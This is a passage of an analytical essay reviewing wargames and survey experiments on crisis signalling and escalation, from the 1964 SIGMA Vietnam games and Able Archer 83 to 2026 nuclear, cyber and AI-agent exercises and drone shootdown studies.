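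The games did influence their players. Schneider says that players drew on their experience at Camp David during the Cuban missile crisis a year later. Ludvik (2019), in *Article Review 120*, repeats a comment by John McNaughton, a Pentagon official, who said during the crisis that it showed how realistic Schelling's games were. Neither account includes a decision that would have gone differently without the games.

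### SIGMA, 1964

Between 1962 and 1967 the Pentagon ran ten games on Southeast Asia, known as the SIGMA series. The two played in 1964 tested an argument by Walt Rostow, the State Department's head of policy planning, that a credible threat to bomb North Vietnam's industry would make its leaders call off the Viet Cong, the communist insurgents in the South. Rostow thought Ho Chi Minh, the North's leader, was no longer a guerrilla with nothing to lose, because he now had factories to protect. Harold Ford, a CIA officer who watched the first of the two games, gives this account in *The US Decision to Go Big in Vietnam*.

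SIGMA I-64 ran from April 6 to 9. The catalogue entry for the Joint War Games Agency's *SIGMA I-64 Final Report* lists three teams of about 15 people and two moves. One team played the United States and South Vietnam, another played North Vietnam and the Viet Cong, and the third played China. Most of the military players were middle-ranking officers, and some on the American team firmly believed that air power could bring victory. The team bombed the North, which suffered heavy damage but kept increasing the pressure on the South. The game ended without a decision. The American team could widen the war and risk bringing in China, or begin to back down and lose credibility.

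In September, higher-ranking officials played SIGMA II-64. National Security Adviser McGeorge Bundy agreed to take part, according to the catalogue entry for Smith's *SIGMA II-64 Memorandum from W.Y. Smith to Bundy*. Ford calls the outcome similar and depressing. The Los Angeles Times' *1964 U.S. War Game an Accurate Forecast of Failure in Vietnam* (1985) reports that Robert Johnson, a State Department official who led a study of the bombing plan, recalled a game that summer in which Hanoi responded to bombing by sending more troops south.

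Johnson's study had already identified the error in Rostow's argument. Hanoi cared more about controlling all of Vietnam than about keeping its factories. The signal was clear enough, and US intelligence officers thought Hanoi's leaders were acutely aware of how vulnerable their industry was. But Washington judged the value of the factories by its own standards and assumed that Hanoi would give up as much to save them. A credible threat that is correctly understood can still fail for this reason.

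Some of the forecasts were very close to what happened. According to the Hoover Institution's *To War or Not to War* (2024), the players had Marines landing at Da Nang on February 26, 1965, and the real Marines arrived on March 8. President Johnson had ordered preparations for graduated military pressure in March 1964, before either game, and the officials were playing with plans that resembled the real ones. Their forecast of Hanoi's reaction is therefore more impressive than the landing date, because they could not have derived it from American plans.

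Policy did not change, and sustained bombing began in March 1965. Some participants had taken the result seriously. *The Wargames That Prophesized America's Defeat in Vietnam* (Schneider and Ganz, 2024) reports that the games made CIA Director John McCone and Undersecretary of State George Ball less confident in bombing. Ball asked the secretary of state why the government was considering air action that a recent wargame had shown to be ineffective. But General Curtis LeMay, the head of the Air Force, claimed that SIGMA I had been rigged, and Bundy and Defense Secretary Robert McNamara also dismissed the games. Schneider and Ganz found no evidence that the results went beyond McNamara to the president, but Robert Johnson thought the president had probably read them.

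LeMay's complaint can't be dismissed, because the control team decided what the bombs achieved. But the games in the series produced similar results with different players and scenarios. Two CIA officers who played in SIGMA I had the opposite complaint. They told McCone that players had too readily assumed that attacks on the North would weaken the insurgency, and had underestimated American and foreign public opinion. As far as Ford knows, nobody responded.

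Officials also had a reason to ignore the games that was unrelated to the games' design. South Vietnam was collapsing, and Johnson's group, despite its doubts about bombing, had no better strategy. Ford adds that senior policymakers were more worried about America's position in the world than about Vietnam. A game that shows a plan will fail is of limited use to people who believe that doing nothing would be worse. Publicity may not help much either. Schneider and Ganz note that results from recent games on a war over Taiwan made headlines by showing depleted munitions, yet as of 2024 the United States had not increased its stocks.

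### Why senior players held back

*Would U.S. Leaders Push the Button?* (Pauly 2018) examines the records of 26 American political-military games played between 1958 and 1972, including SIGMA I-64. Players used nuclear weapons in only two of them. In DETEX, one of the games without nuclear use, the designers tried to make small nuclear weapons as attractive and safe to use as possible, but the American players still could not see how using them would deter further attack.

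Pauly searched the records for the reasons players gave against using nuclear weapons. By Ludvik's count, they mentioned fear of retaliation in 12 games, doubts about military usefulness in nine and damage to their country's or their own reputation in eight. They raised moral objections in only three, and worried about setting a precedent in one. Senior players were more reluctant to use nuclear weapons than Stanford undergraduates who played similar games in the 1960s, so experiments on students may exaggerate how readily governments would use them.

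Ludvik considers about a quarter of the coding decisions debatable. He also objects that Pauly describes most scenarios in only a few words, which makes it hard to tell when restraint is surprising. If a crisis in Poland gave NATO no reason to fight, for example, it is not surprising that nobody fired a nuclear weapon. The participants also said almost nothing about morality, which is hard to interpret. Ludvik takes this as evidence against a strong nuclear taboo among policymakers. Emery replies, in effect, that strategists of the period treated ethics as a private matter, so moral feeling could have influenced their choices without appearing in the minutes.

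### Proud Prophet, 1983

Pauly's sample ends in 1972. Proud Prophet, the best-known American game of the 1980s, took place in Washington in June 1983 and went very differently from the games in that sample. Most of what the public knows about it comes from *The Second Nuclear Age*, a 2012 book by Paul Bracken, a political scientist who took part. According to Bracken, Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger and General John Vessey, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, secretly played their own roles, and the teams worked from actual war plans.

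The game tested several strategies then under discussion for a war with the Soviet Union. One was to fire a small number of nuclear weapons if NATO was losing in Europe. The strikes were meant to persuade Moscow to stop by showing both resolve and restraint, since most of the arsenal would be held back. The Soviet team saw only a nuclear attack on its country and retaliated on a huge scale. The Americans responded in kind. Bracken puts the deaths in the first exchanges at half a billion.

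In this game, the sender thought its signal clearly showed restraint because it knew how many weapons it had not fired, but the receiver had to judge by the ones that landed. Bracken says the game discredited several of the strategies it tested and ended much of the loose official talk about limited nuclear war. That is plausible, especially if the defense secretary saw the result for himself. But President Reagan also faced mass protests against nuclear weapons and was himself horrified by the prospect of nuclear war, so it is hard to say how much of the change in tone was due to the game. It was also a single game with an American team playing the Soviets, and the Pentagon has released only part of the official report.

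### Able Archer 83, an exercise that may have looked like an attack

Five months later NATO held Able Archer 83, a command exercise in which headquarters staff rehearsed the procedures for releasing nuclear weapons. Soviet intelligence had by then spent two years looking for signs of a surprise attack, a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner in September, and new American missiles were about to arrive in West Germany. During the exercise, Soviet air units in East Germany and Poland went on heightened alert. Leonard Perroots, the US Air Force's intelligence chief in Europe, advised against raising the American alert level in response.

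Historians disagree about how frightened the Soviets were. A review by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, completed in 1990 and declassified in 2015, concluded that the United States may have unintentionally put its relations with the Soviet Union on a hair trigger. Nate Jones takes the danger seriously in his 2016 book *Able Archer 83*. American documents released in 2021 strengthen this case by describing Soviet air units preparing for the immediate use of nuclear weapons.

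In *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020), Simon Miles argues instead that Warsaw Pact intelligence followed the exercise closely and knew what it was, and that no good evidence shows Soviet leaders expected an attack. A 1984 US intelligence estimate had also concluded that Soviet leaders did not see a real danger of imminent war. The Soviet government also had a reason to appear frightened, because fear of war strengthened Western opposition to the new missiles.

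The alert fits both accounts, because a commander who is fairly sure he is watching an exercise may still arm his aircraft in case he is wrong. Miles makes the stronger case about the leadership, since there is little direct evidence that it panicked, but the absence of panic would not have made the situation safe. If an American commander had seen Soviet aircraft being armed and matched the alert, Moscow would have had a new signal to interpret. Perroots's advice avoided this, but the Soviets could see only that nothing had changed, so they could hardly have recognised it as restraint.

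Long before that, Nitze had disguised the Berlin game as a "Conference on NATO Long Range Planning" because he thought it could be very damaging if people in the government or the public misinterpreted it.

### Azure Dragon

The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank in Washington, held its Azure Dragon exercise in October 2025 to identify gaps in American military capabilities. *Limited Nuclear War Over Taiwan* (Keay and Peters, 2026) reports that 15 people with policy, political and defence backgrounds played the American and Chinese sides for four turns. The scenario began in 2030, three weeks into a Chinese invasion of Taiwan.

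In the first turn the American team signaled by moving aircraft carrying nuclear bombs to bases in South Korea and Japan, and it later sent nuclear-capable bombers to Darwin in Australia. Keay and Peters write that the Chinese team repeatedly disregarded this posturing because it thought Washington lacked the will to follow through. But in their account of the individual turns, the Chinese team did respond, by increasing the danger to the countries that hosted the aircraft. After the first deployment it feared a nuclear strike on its beachhead, threatened Guam, and warned America's allies that hosting the aircraft made them legitimate nuclear targets. It then attacked the bombers in Darwin with conventional warheads.

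In the last turn, the American team had almost run out of conventional munitions and jet fuel, and it used nuclear weapons against Chinese airbases, including some on the mainland. The Chinese players said afterwards that they would have retaliated and kept fighting.

The game ended with the first nuclear strike, so it provides almost no evidence for Keay and Peters' conclusion that nuclear escalation could stay below a large-scale exchange. Three-quarters of the players' survey responses agreed that nuclear use could be limited to the region, but the players had not tested this in the game. Elsewhere in the report, Keay and Peters write that a large-scale exchange would have followed if the game had continued. The American team came to prefer an alternative, a nuclear strike on the beachhead in the first turn, but nobody played it.

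The sponsor's question also influenced the result. Heritage wanted to find shortfalls. Its scenario gave the United States less than 40% of what it needed in some categories of munitions and fuel, and gave China a weapon that can deliver warheads from a partial orbit. The players concluded that the United States needed larger stocks and more kinds of regional nuclear weapons. The game is useful for studying how people behave when they run short, but its scenario assumed the shortage.

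### Livermore's three-front war

In February 2026, Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons, brought specialists together to look for "theories of victory", meaning explanations of how particular actions would persuade a nuclear-armed enemy to stop fighting. *Toward Improved Theories of Victory in Conflicts with Nuclear-Armed Adversaries* (Buchanan, Kearney and colleagues, 2026) describes a scenario in which Russia attacks a Baltic state and uses four nuclear weapons against NATO, North Korea uses biological weapons and sets off a nuclear weapon as a demonstration, and China eventually invades Taiwan.

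Participants first completed 106 games alone as the United States, with AI playing its allies and enemies. At each of three points they could escalate, de-escalate, continue fighting at the same level or end the conflict. At the workshop they replayed these decisions in randomly assigned roles on all sides.

Half of the solo players escalated at the first decision, and most preferred conventional weapons even after Russia's nuclear attack. Many at the workshop wanted a response that would sober Russia without enraging it. Players on the enemy side generally took such restraint as a sign that the United States feared nuclear war and lacked resolve. Yet participants who discussed Russia's options thought exactly this restraint was its worst case, because NATO could keep fighting with conventional weapons and wear down Russian forces without the dramatic escalation that might split the alliance.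 Participants playing Japan expected the United States to answer with nuclear weapons, because anything less would damage its promises to protect its allies.

Buchanan and colleagues say that the conventional response in Europe directly encouraged the enemy side to take more risks in Asia. It is hard to tell how far the players brought this about, because the invasion of Taiwan appears both in the description of the scenario and among the choices attributed to China's players. The AI opponents rarely escalated, so people who played alone also faced gentler enemies than the human experts provided. (The organisers had trained the AI mainly on the workshop's own reading material.)

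Livermore asked which of four options works and found that none did consistently. Part of the difficulty was that players defined the options differently, and many wanted to escalate in one region while holding back in another. CNAS, a Washington think tank, got a starker result in an earlier game between American and Chinese teams, in which neither side believed the other's nuclear threats (CNAS, 2023). The American players trusted their larger arsenal, while the Chinese teams thought they could use a few nuclear weapons without facing nuclear retaliation.

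These results are not fully independent. Leo Keay, who co-wrote the Heritage report, also helped prepare Livermore's summary, and American organisers recruited the people who played the enemy in both. Some of Livermore's participants proposed asking the American players in the next game what they intend by each action, and comparing their answers with what the allied and enemy players think it means. This would make the game more informative about signals.

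## Cyber crisis simulations

The Chinese team in Azure Dragon could see the bombers that the American team flew to Darwin, but a government that hacks its rival usually hopes nobody will notice, so hacking can hardly signal anything. Strategists have worried for decades that hacking could start a war, and researchers have tested that fear in games with far more players than the Cold War games had. These games are also useful for thinking about AI weapons, because cyber operations and AI weapons both involve software that a rival can't inspect.

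### A cyber weapon against the rival's nuclear command

A nuclear power depends on its nuclear command, control and communications systems (NC3), which warn of attack and carry launch orders. Many scholars expect that a government will use its nuclear weapons while it still can if it fears losing these systems to hackers. Others think that uncertainty about hacking makes governments more careful, or that the real danger is an attacker who trusts a cyber weapon too much.

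Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2023), in *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, tested these ideas with the International Crisis Wargame Series. They ran the game with 580 players in 115 teams, at venues including the US Naval War College, Stanford, and sites in Norway and Argentina, as well as online. About 71% of the players were American, more than half had at least 15 years of professional experience, and 16% had nuclear expertise.

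Each team of four to six people played the cabinet of "Our State", which was disputing a border region with "Other State", an equally strong nuclear neighbour. In the first scenario, Other State stirred up an uprising in the region and claimed it. In the second, it invaded and was considering using nuclear weapons first. For each scenario, the team wrote a plan and chose from 16 actions, and the players then filled in individual surveys.

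The organisers gave each team two handouts, in one of four combinations chosen at random. One handout said whether Our State had a cyber weapon against Other State's NC3, and the other said whether Other State had one against Our State's. The descriptions of the two weapons were nearly identical. An attack had a "high probability of success" and would stop the victim from launching nuclear weapons, but nobody knew for how long.

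| What the team had | Nuclear alert, first scenario | Nuclear use, second scenario | Cyberattack on rival's NC3, second scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber weapon only | 41% | 21% | 82% |
| Cyber weapon and vulnerability | 38% | 11% | 92% |
| Vulnerability only | 28% | 0% | Just over 30%, combined with the row below |
| Neither | 28% | 0% | Just over 30%, combined with the row above |

No team used nuclear weapons in the first scenario. In the second, 81% of teams put their nuclear forces on alert. The rate was almost 90% among teams with the cyber weapon and lowest among those with only the vulnerability.

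Each condition had roughly 29 teams, so the difference between 41% and 28% on alert is only about four teams and could easily be chance. The result on nuclear use is firmer. About nine teams used nuclear weapons, and all of them had the cyber weapon. If the weapon made no difference, the probability of that would be around 1 in 500.

The players' explanations also count against the theory that fear leads to a first strike. Among teams with only the vulnerability, 60% of players in the first scenario and 48% in the second said it had made them more restrained with nuclear weapons. Some doubted that their own weapons would launch. Players with the cyber weapon mostly used it to limit Other State's ability to launch a nuclear attack. In the second scenario, 43 teams described plans to disable Other State's nuclear forces. Twenty relied on the cyber weapon alone, 19 combined it with other attacks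 such as air strikes, and four left it out.

Schneider and colleagues call this overconfidence. That is a little unfair to the teams that had the weapon, because the handout said it would probably work. Stronger evidence of overconfidence is that just over 30% of the teams without the weapon still included it in their plans. Many vulnerable teams also planned to patch their own systems, although the handout said it was unclear how.

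The organisers deliberately made the weapon more powerful than any that is likely to exist. Schneider's later article, *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability*, argues that command centres are among the hardest targets to hack, because attackers may need physical access to cables or must intercept encrypted signals. The article also warns, though the game did not test this, that hackers who tamper with warning data so that operators stop trusting any of it may be a greater danger than those who switch systems off.

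### Announcements that nobody received

Some vulnerable teams delegated the launch decision in advance to lower-ranking commanders or to machines. One authorised its commanders to retaliate with nuclear weapons for a nuclear attack or a successful cyberattack on its NC3, and planned to tell Other State that it had done so. Another planned to announce that every nuclear site would retaliate if Our State was attacked with nuclear weapons or lost the war. Schneider and colleagues support this finding with individual plans, so the evidence is weaker than the figures in the table, but it shows that players told to expect hacking sometimes gave up human control without being prompted.

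These teams were trying to make it hard for themselves to back down. The game can't show whether that would have worked, because nobody played Other State and no control team decided what happened next. A team could announce a doomsday order without facing a rival who disbelieved it or attacked in panic, and could use nuclear weapons without suffering any consequences in the game.

The rival's absence from the game matters even more for the cyber weapon. Many players considered it less escalatory because it was covert. One team wanted to keep its cyberattack on Other State's nuclear command "undercover" while also using it to show that it could defend itself, two aims that are hard to achieve with the same act. Other State would have found its launch system disabled in the middle of a war, with no way of knowing whether missiles would follow. It could have seen the attack as the start of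 a disarming strike, even if the attacking team thought it was a mild step, but the game recorded only the attacking team's view.

Players also valued the territory by their own standards. Americans in particular struggled to see why a state would fight over a semi-autonomous region that lacked a strategic asset, and they seized on a port mentioned only in the briefing booklet.

### Whether cyberattacks provoke escalation

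For *What Do We Know About Cyber Escalation* (Atlantic Council, 2019), Benjamin Jensen and Brandon Valeriano surveyed about 1,000 adults in each of the United States, Russia and Israel about a simpler crisis. Respondents advised "Green", a nuclear power in a territorial dispute with its rival "Purple". Jensen and Valeriano randomly varied whether the crisis began with a cyber incident and whether Green's options included cyber operations. Respondents could recommend de-escalation, a proportional response or escalation.

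About 10% of Americans, 16% of Russians and 5.5% of Israelis recommended escalation. The cyber incident made almost no difference. In the combined published counts for the three countries, 10.5% recommended escalation when the crisis began with a cyber incident and 10.3% when it did not.

The same counts offer little support for Jensen and Valeriano's stronger claim that cyber operations are an off-ramp that helps states avoid military force. With cyber options available, 46.0% of respondents chose to de-escalate, compared with 45.4% without them. The share was higher with cyber options among Russians (53% versus 49%) but lower among Israelis (45% versus 49%), and either difference could be due to chance.

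Better support comes from the Americans who wanted a proportional response. About 42% of them chose a show of military force when they had no cyber options, compared with about 27% when cyber options were available. But shows of force also became less popular in the other two countries, and any option tends to lose support when people have more options to choose from.

Michael Fischerkeller, a researcher at the Institute for Defense Analyses, makes a similar objection. In the institute's version of his critique, he calls the de-escalation claims extrapolations because the studies' designs could not show whether cyber operations calm a military crisis. In *What do we know about cyber operations during militarized crises*, he adds that two nuclear-armed peers have never used cyber operations against each other in such a crisis. Jensen, Valeriano and Whitt (2024) have since revisited the question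 with an experimental wargame in *How cyber operations can reduce escalation pressures*, and they still argue that cyber operations can reduce escalation.

Players in other games were also cautious about hacking. Jensen and Valeriano describe Schneider's analysis of wargames from 2011 to 2016, in which government officials used offensive cyber operations only after conventional strikes had begun, and worried that these operations would raise the risk of nuclear escalation. In the International Crisis Wargame, by contrast, 40% of teams included cyberattacks on military targets in the first scenario, when few wanted to fight. The Monkey Cage's *Frankly, the United States is under attack* (2018) describes "Netwar", a game about a weak and corrupt state. Players running the government used hacking to repress domestic opponents, who blackmailed the state by leaking its secrets.

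Borghard and Lonergan (2019) attribute the general lack of escalation to the limits of cyberattacks, which have uncertain and often small effects. A government will therefore rarely think that one justifies a military response. If they are right, the lack of escalation would not be reassuring about a cyberattack that killed thousands of people.

### Equal deaths, different anger

*Cyber and Cross-Domain Deterrence* (Schneider 2018) describes a survey of almost 1,100 Americans by Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider. Respondents read one of nine scenarios in which a cyber, conventional or nuclear attack on an American power plant caused economic damage, deaths or radioactive fallout. This design separates the means of attack from its effects.

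Kreps and Schneider reported the results in Good Authority, a political science site. When an attack killed thousands, 42% of respondents supported retaliatory airstrikes if it was a cyberattack, 55% if it was conventional and 62% if it was nuclear. Support therefore depended partly on the means of attack, even when the death toll was the same. Kreps and Schneider suggest that Americans may be unable to imagine a cyberattack on the scale of September 11, in which case they might show less restraint after a real one. They also point out that the culprit would be harder to identify and that deaths from a failed power grid or water supply might come days later.

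Doubt about the attacker's identity may explain much of the gap. A later survey experiment, *Responding to uncertainty*, argues that the most important factors are how sure people are about who attacked them and how soon they find out. In *Cyberattacks and public opinion*, Jardine, Porter and Shandler found that, among 2,025 Americans, less certain attribution reduced support for retaliation, although the effect depended on whom people suspected.

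The scale of the harm also matters. According to The World's *Ladder theory part II* (2022), Leal and Musgrave found that people wanted the harshest retaliation for cyberattacks that killed. Respondents treated billions of dollars in economic damage as about equal to several deaths. A government that chose an economic attack because it thought this was much milder than killing could therefore provoke a stronger reaction than it expected.

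### Why hacking makes a weak signal

The theory of costly signals explains much of the difficulty. Building a cyber weapon takes skilled people and years of work, but these sunk costs impress only a rival who knows about them. If the owner demonstrates the weapon, the rival can find the flaw it exploits and patch it, whereas a state can test a missile in public and still have missiles that work. Jensen and Valeriano mention that in June 2019 the United States revealed, as a deterrent, that it had planted malware in Russia's electricity grid. The disclosure also gave Russian engineers a reason to look for the malware.

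Tying hands is no easier, because although a leader can promise to retaliate, a promise to attack a particular network warns its owner. If the leader then does nothing, voters may never know, because a broken promise of a secret attack looks the same as a kept one. Schneider's 2018 review found no evidence from wargames that cyber operations were effective signals, partly because players had trouble linking an action to an effect and could take a cyber threat for cheap talk.

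A rival who finds an intrusion has to guess its purpose, and the intruder may not have intended it as a signal. Ben Buchanan and Fiona Cunningham's *Preparing the Cyber Battlefield* (2020) describes how a government could strike first because it mistook ordinary spying for preparations to attack, or because it correctly recognised such preparations.

Booth and Reddie (2026), in *Can Cyber Operations Be Deterred*, examined threats more directly in a wargame called Tantalus, with 1,090 players in 394 games. Players privately chose an action, then received any threats from the other players. If a threat concerned the planned action, they could change their minds before acting. This let the researchers record what players would have done without the threat, which is almost never possible in real crises.

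Threats of cyberattack changed players' minds less often than nuclear threats did. Threats of punishment worked about as well against planned cyberattacks as against planned conventional attacks, but players made them less often against cyberattacks. Cyberattacks may therefore make poor threats, even though ordinary threats can deter them.

The game probably makes cyber threats look more effective than they are. Booth and Reddie infer that players did not doubt their rivals' ability to carry out the threats, whereas a real government often would. Some players may also have dropped a plan simply because they had a chance to reconsider it. Only players who received a relevant threat got that chance, so the game is better for comparing kinds of threat than for measuring how well any of them works.

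### Congress plays against an AI

On July 21, 2026, the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, ran a tabletop exercise for members of two House committees. The members played the US government, and an AI agent called Red Kraken played the Chinese government. According to CSIS's *Red Kraken*, which Jensen wrote with Emily Harding, CSIS trained the agent on Chinese doctrine and more than 150 documented Chinese cyber operations.

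The scenario began in the summer of 2027 with a huge Chinese military exercise that effectively quarantined Taiwan. In each of three moves, both sides divided a limited number of tokens among ten targets. Five were traditional, such as ports and freight rail, and five involved AI and data, such as logistics software and prompt injection (feeding malicious instructions to an AI system). A side won a target by placing at least three more tokens there than its opponent.

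Red Kraken first focused on West Coast ports, disrupting them for three to five days. It then attacked the ports again, along with the commercial software and IT services that connect them to shippers and the military. In the last move, it attacked undefended AI logistics tools, corrupting the data that people used to schedule and route cargo. Jensen and Harding conclude that China could use such attacks to delay American forces while keeping its intentions unclear.

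The rules made part of this result very likely, because Red Kraken chose its targets in response to the American defences. Suppose each side had 20 tokens and the defenders put two on every target. An attacker who saw this could put five on each of four targets and win all four. A player who moves second can always find some gap, however good the defence. The exercise can still draw attention to a gap that matters, and military dependence on commercial freight software is a plausible one.

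The House Committee on Homeland Security's *House Homeland, China Select Members Participate in War Game Exercise* (2026) describes an exercise on the implications of China obtaining AI as capable as Anthropic's Claude Mythos. The exercise had no comparison group facing a less capable attacker, so it can't show how much difference the AI made. Representative Michael McCaul, who led the members' participation, concluded that the United States must gain a decisive lead in the AI race, but the game was about where to place defensive tokens and could not have tested that conclusion.

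Jensen and Harding also write that the exercise demonstrated how well a trained agent can mimic Beijing, but they had no Chinese decisions to compare it with. Documented operations are only those that somebody discovered, and the agent's training material included CSIS's own studies of cyber strategy, so it may have played China as American analysts imagine it. They recommend that Congress fund more games with AI agents, like the one CSIS had just run.

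Defense One's *Lawmakers get taste of AI-enabled cyberattacks in China-Taiwan war game* reports that the members had to work out whether Beijing was applying pressure, imposing a blockade or preparing to invade, and whether moving American forces would deter China or make the crisis worse. The organisers asked reporters to leave before play began, and Jensen and Harding's account covers where the tokens went but not how the members answered these questions. The exercise may have been worthwhile as a teaching game, but to learn about signals, the organisers would need to record what members thought each attack meant and repeat the game with Chinese experts playing Beijing.

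### What carries over to AI weapons

AI weapons, like cyber weapons, can have capabilities that are hidden from rivals. In Horowitz's reworking of the Cuban blockade, a rival can see the ships but not how their software is set. CSIS later adapted a cyber game to study how players behave when they do not know what a rival's AI can do.

Doubt about attribution differs between cyberattacks and AI weapons. The victim of a cyberattack may not know who did it, or even whether it was a government, and exercises on criminal misuse of AI cover the possibility that it wasn't. When a drone boat fires, the victim usually knows whose boat it was but may not know whether anyone decided to fire. The surveys found that people are less willing to retaliate when they are unsure of the culprit. They did not test whether people would be as reluctant to retaliate against a known culprit who blamed the software.

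Uncertainty about effects is a closer parallel between cyber operations and AI weapons. A commander can't be sure how a weapon's AI will behave against an unfamiliar enemy, just as a hacker can't be sure how long an intrusion will last. Players in the International Crisis Wargame tended to assume the best when they were unsure, trusting their own weapon and expecting to fix their own weakness, and commanders may do the same with AI.

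Some teams' decision to delegate nuclear launches suggests another danger. A boat that waits for human approval needs a working link to its operator. If a rival jams or hacks that link, the defender has a reason to let the boat act without approval, as drones in Ukraine already do when they lose contact. An attack meant to make the boats harmless could therefore remove the human who was keeping them from firing.

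Two differences limit the comparison with cyber operations. Ships and aircraft are visible, so a government can still show resolve by sending expensive drone boats to a blockade line, where a rival can count them. The owner also can't remove the boats with a software patch.

AI weapons can also kill people immediately, with bullets and missiles. Participants in the cyber studies may have shown restraint largely because the attacks were hard to trace, slow to cause deaths or not lethal. In Kreps and Schneider's survey, support for airstrikes was 13 points higher after a conventional attack than after a cyberattack with the same death toll. A drone boat sinking a patrol vessel is a conventional attack, regardless of the boat's software.

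## Games with drones and autonomous forces

The rival in the drone-boat blockade might also shoot first. If it sinks a boat with nobody on board, the defender loses a machine and has no dead sailors to avenge. The defender therefore risks less by sending the boat into danger, but the rival may also have less reason to fear retaliation for sinking it. The crew is part of what makes a warship a strong signal. A government can't easily ignore the deaths of its sailors, so sending them into danger helps commit it to respond if they are attacked. A rival who sees an empty boat may conclude that the defender has committed itself to very little.

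### One shootdown, with and without a crew

In October 2015 Turkey shot down a Russian drone that had strayed into its airspace, and Russia publicly ignored the incident. A month later Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet, and Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria. *Wargame of Drones* (Lin-Greenberg, 2022) starts from this contrast and tests it with a game that varied only whether the lost aircraft was a drone or crewed.

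In the scenario, the fictional state of Katunia has a border dispute with Dakastan, an American ally. A Katunian missile brings down an unarmed US reconnaissance aircraft over Dakastan, and the wreckage falls in Katunia. Lin-Greenberg randomly assigned 28 people with military experience to seven teams, each playing the same planning cell at a US air operations centre. Four teams learned that they had lost a Predator drone, and the other three learned that they had lost an MC-12 plane and its crew of four. Each team had 30 minutes to write a response for a senior commander, while note-takers recorded the discussion.

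| What the team planned or discussed | Lost a drone (4 teams) | Lost a crewed plane (3 teams) |
|---|---|---|
| Military strikes on Katunia | 0 | 3 |
| A military operation to recover remains or wreckage | 1, only if easy | 2 |
| Fear of unwanted escalation | 4 | 2 |
| Fear of looking weak | 3 | 2 |
| A wish to punish Katunia | 0 | 2 |

The teams that lost a drone worried about looking weak roughly as often as the others, and more than Lin-Greenberg had expected, but they thought a smaller response would be enough. One moved its flights away from the border and asked diplomats to condemn the attack. Another raised the alert level and sent a further reconnaissance flight to show resolve. One team agreed that "we are not going to war over a Predator." The teams that had lost a crew spoke more angrily, but they also tried to limit the damage, for example by targeting aircraft hangars or a single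 missile site.

If the type of aircraft made no difference and three of the seven teams would have planned strikes anyway, the chance that all three would be assigned to the crewed group is 1 in 35. The difference is therefore unlikely to be luck, but seven teams are too few to estimate its size.

The game can't separate the effect of a crew from the effect of four deaths, because losing the crewed plane always meant four deaths. Lin-Greenberg's follow-up survey of 158 US military officers separates them better by varying whether the pilot of a crewed plane died, was captured or got out safely. On average, the officers chose milder responses to the loss of a drone than to the loss of a crewed plane, even when the pilot survived. They seem to have treated crewed aircraft as a different category, whatever happened to the people inside.

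Price doesn't seem to explain the gap. An MC-12 costs $17 million and a Predator just over $4 million, but the teams that lost an MC-12 talked about its crew and never mentioned money. In June 2019 Iran shot down a $130 million US Navy Global Hawk drone. President Trump said it would have made a big difference if someone had been on board, and the United States responded with a cyberattack. The World's *Ladder theory part I* (2022) also credits the lack of a crew with keeping the incident from starting a wider war. That is probably right, though nobody can know how Trump would have responded if a pilot had died.

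All of the players were planning for the American military, and politicians might have worried more about public opinion. Each team lost only one aircraft, and Katunia never responded because the game had only one move. One of the teams that lost a drone also planned to send fighter jets to escort later drone flights and threatened to use force if Katunia attacked again. The escorts would have put pilots back within range of the same missiles, so a second shootdown could have killed someone.

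### How rivals read a drone

Lin-Greenberg's teams had no opponent, so the game provides little evidence of how a rival would interpret a drone. In CNAS's *Game of Drones*, a two-day wargame held in October 2015, teams played against each other in pairs across 12 scenarios, each with up to four moves. Two teams played major powers, one a minor power and one an armed group. Every team could choose from both drones and traditional forces in every scenario, so there was no comparison group without drones, and the findings are the organisers' observations.

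State teams flew drones in places where they might not have risked a pilot, and their opponents shot the drones down without hesitation. Teams also found that using drones signalled hesitancy or a lack of resolve. Both sides therefore largely agreed that sending a drone was a weak signal. In a maritime dispute, one team preferred a crewed patrol plane because, with a crew in danger, a rival who acted against it would look more clearly like the aggressor.

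CNAS also suggests that a government might send drones in the hope that its rival will shoot them down and look aggressive. This is hard to reconcile with the patrol-plane team's reasoning, because if onlookers don't much mind the loss of a drone, shooting one down won't do much harm to the rival's image. Bait makes more sense on a battlefield. *An Experiment in Tactical Wargaming with Platforms Enabled by Artificial Intelligence* (Tarraf, Gilmore and colleagues, 2020) describes a RAND experiment in which players fought small ground battles between American and Russian forces. The players used robotic combat vehicles as armed scouts and often explicitly as bait, presumably because an enemy who fires on one gives away his position.

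In the CNAS game, the armed group was too weak to launch another attack, so it fitted fake missiles to an unarmed drone and flew it over an enemy base while a second drone filmed the flight. It then released the video, which gave it a small deterrent and time to rebuild its forces.

State teams also tried to intercept drones and escort them out of their airspace, as air forces do with crewed planes. This worked less well because the teams were unsure how to communicate with the operator. A drone that makes its own decisions might have no operator to contact. Escorting is useful in a crisis because it lets a government object without destroying anything. Without it, the main choices are to tolerate the drone, jam it or shoot it down.

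### RAND's game around Japan

RAND's *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), by Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues, describes a game in which machines made some of the decisions, whereas a human pilot flies a Predator remotely. It was a single exploratory game about a future conflict in East Asia, where China, the United States and American allies had all fielded large numbers of AI and uncrewed systems.

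The sides combined people and machines in opposite ways. The United States and Japan mostly kept people in charge of decisions and sent machines into the field. China left many battlefield decisions to AI, but people still crewed much of its force because it had modernised slowly. Junichi Fukuda, writing for the Sasakawa Peace Foundation in Japan, gives this account of what happened:

1. China declared that it would impose its will on the region. The United States responded with a cyberattack that cut a Chinese aircraft carrier off from Laoshi, China's central AI system for advising commanders. The attack achieved little because the carrier was not very modern.
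2. The United States and Japan held a large exercise around the Senkaku Islands and set their ships' missile defences to full autonomy. China watched.
3. On the advice of its AI, China sent one destroyer to blockade one Japanese port. The American side was bewildered and saw no point in the move, and the blockade failed.
4. China took a harder line and began unrestricted submarine operations, using AI and ship-launched drones to keep Japanese civilian ships in port. An uncrewed Japanese cargo ship went down.
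5. The United States and Japan sent forces to hunt the submarines, and China shot down some of their uncrewed aircraft. The allies decided that this was unacceptable and sank a crewed Chinese submarine, causing the first deaths of the conflict.
6. China launched a full-scale missile attack on the American and Japanese fleets near the Senkakus. The fleets took casualties and withdrew out of range, and China declared victory.

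The American players said that they would have considered attacking China's carriers if the game had continued.

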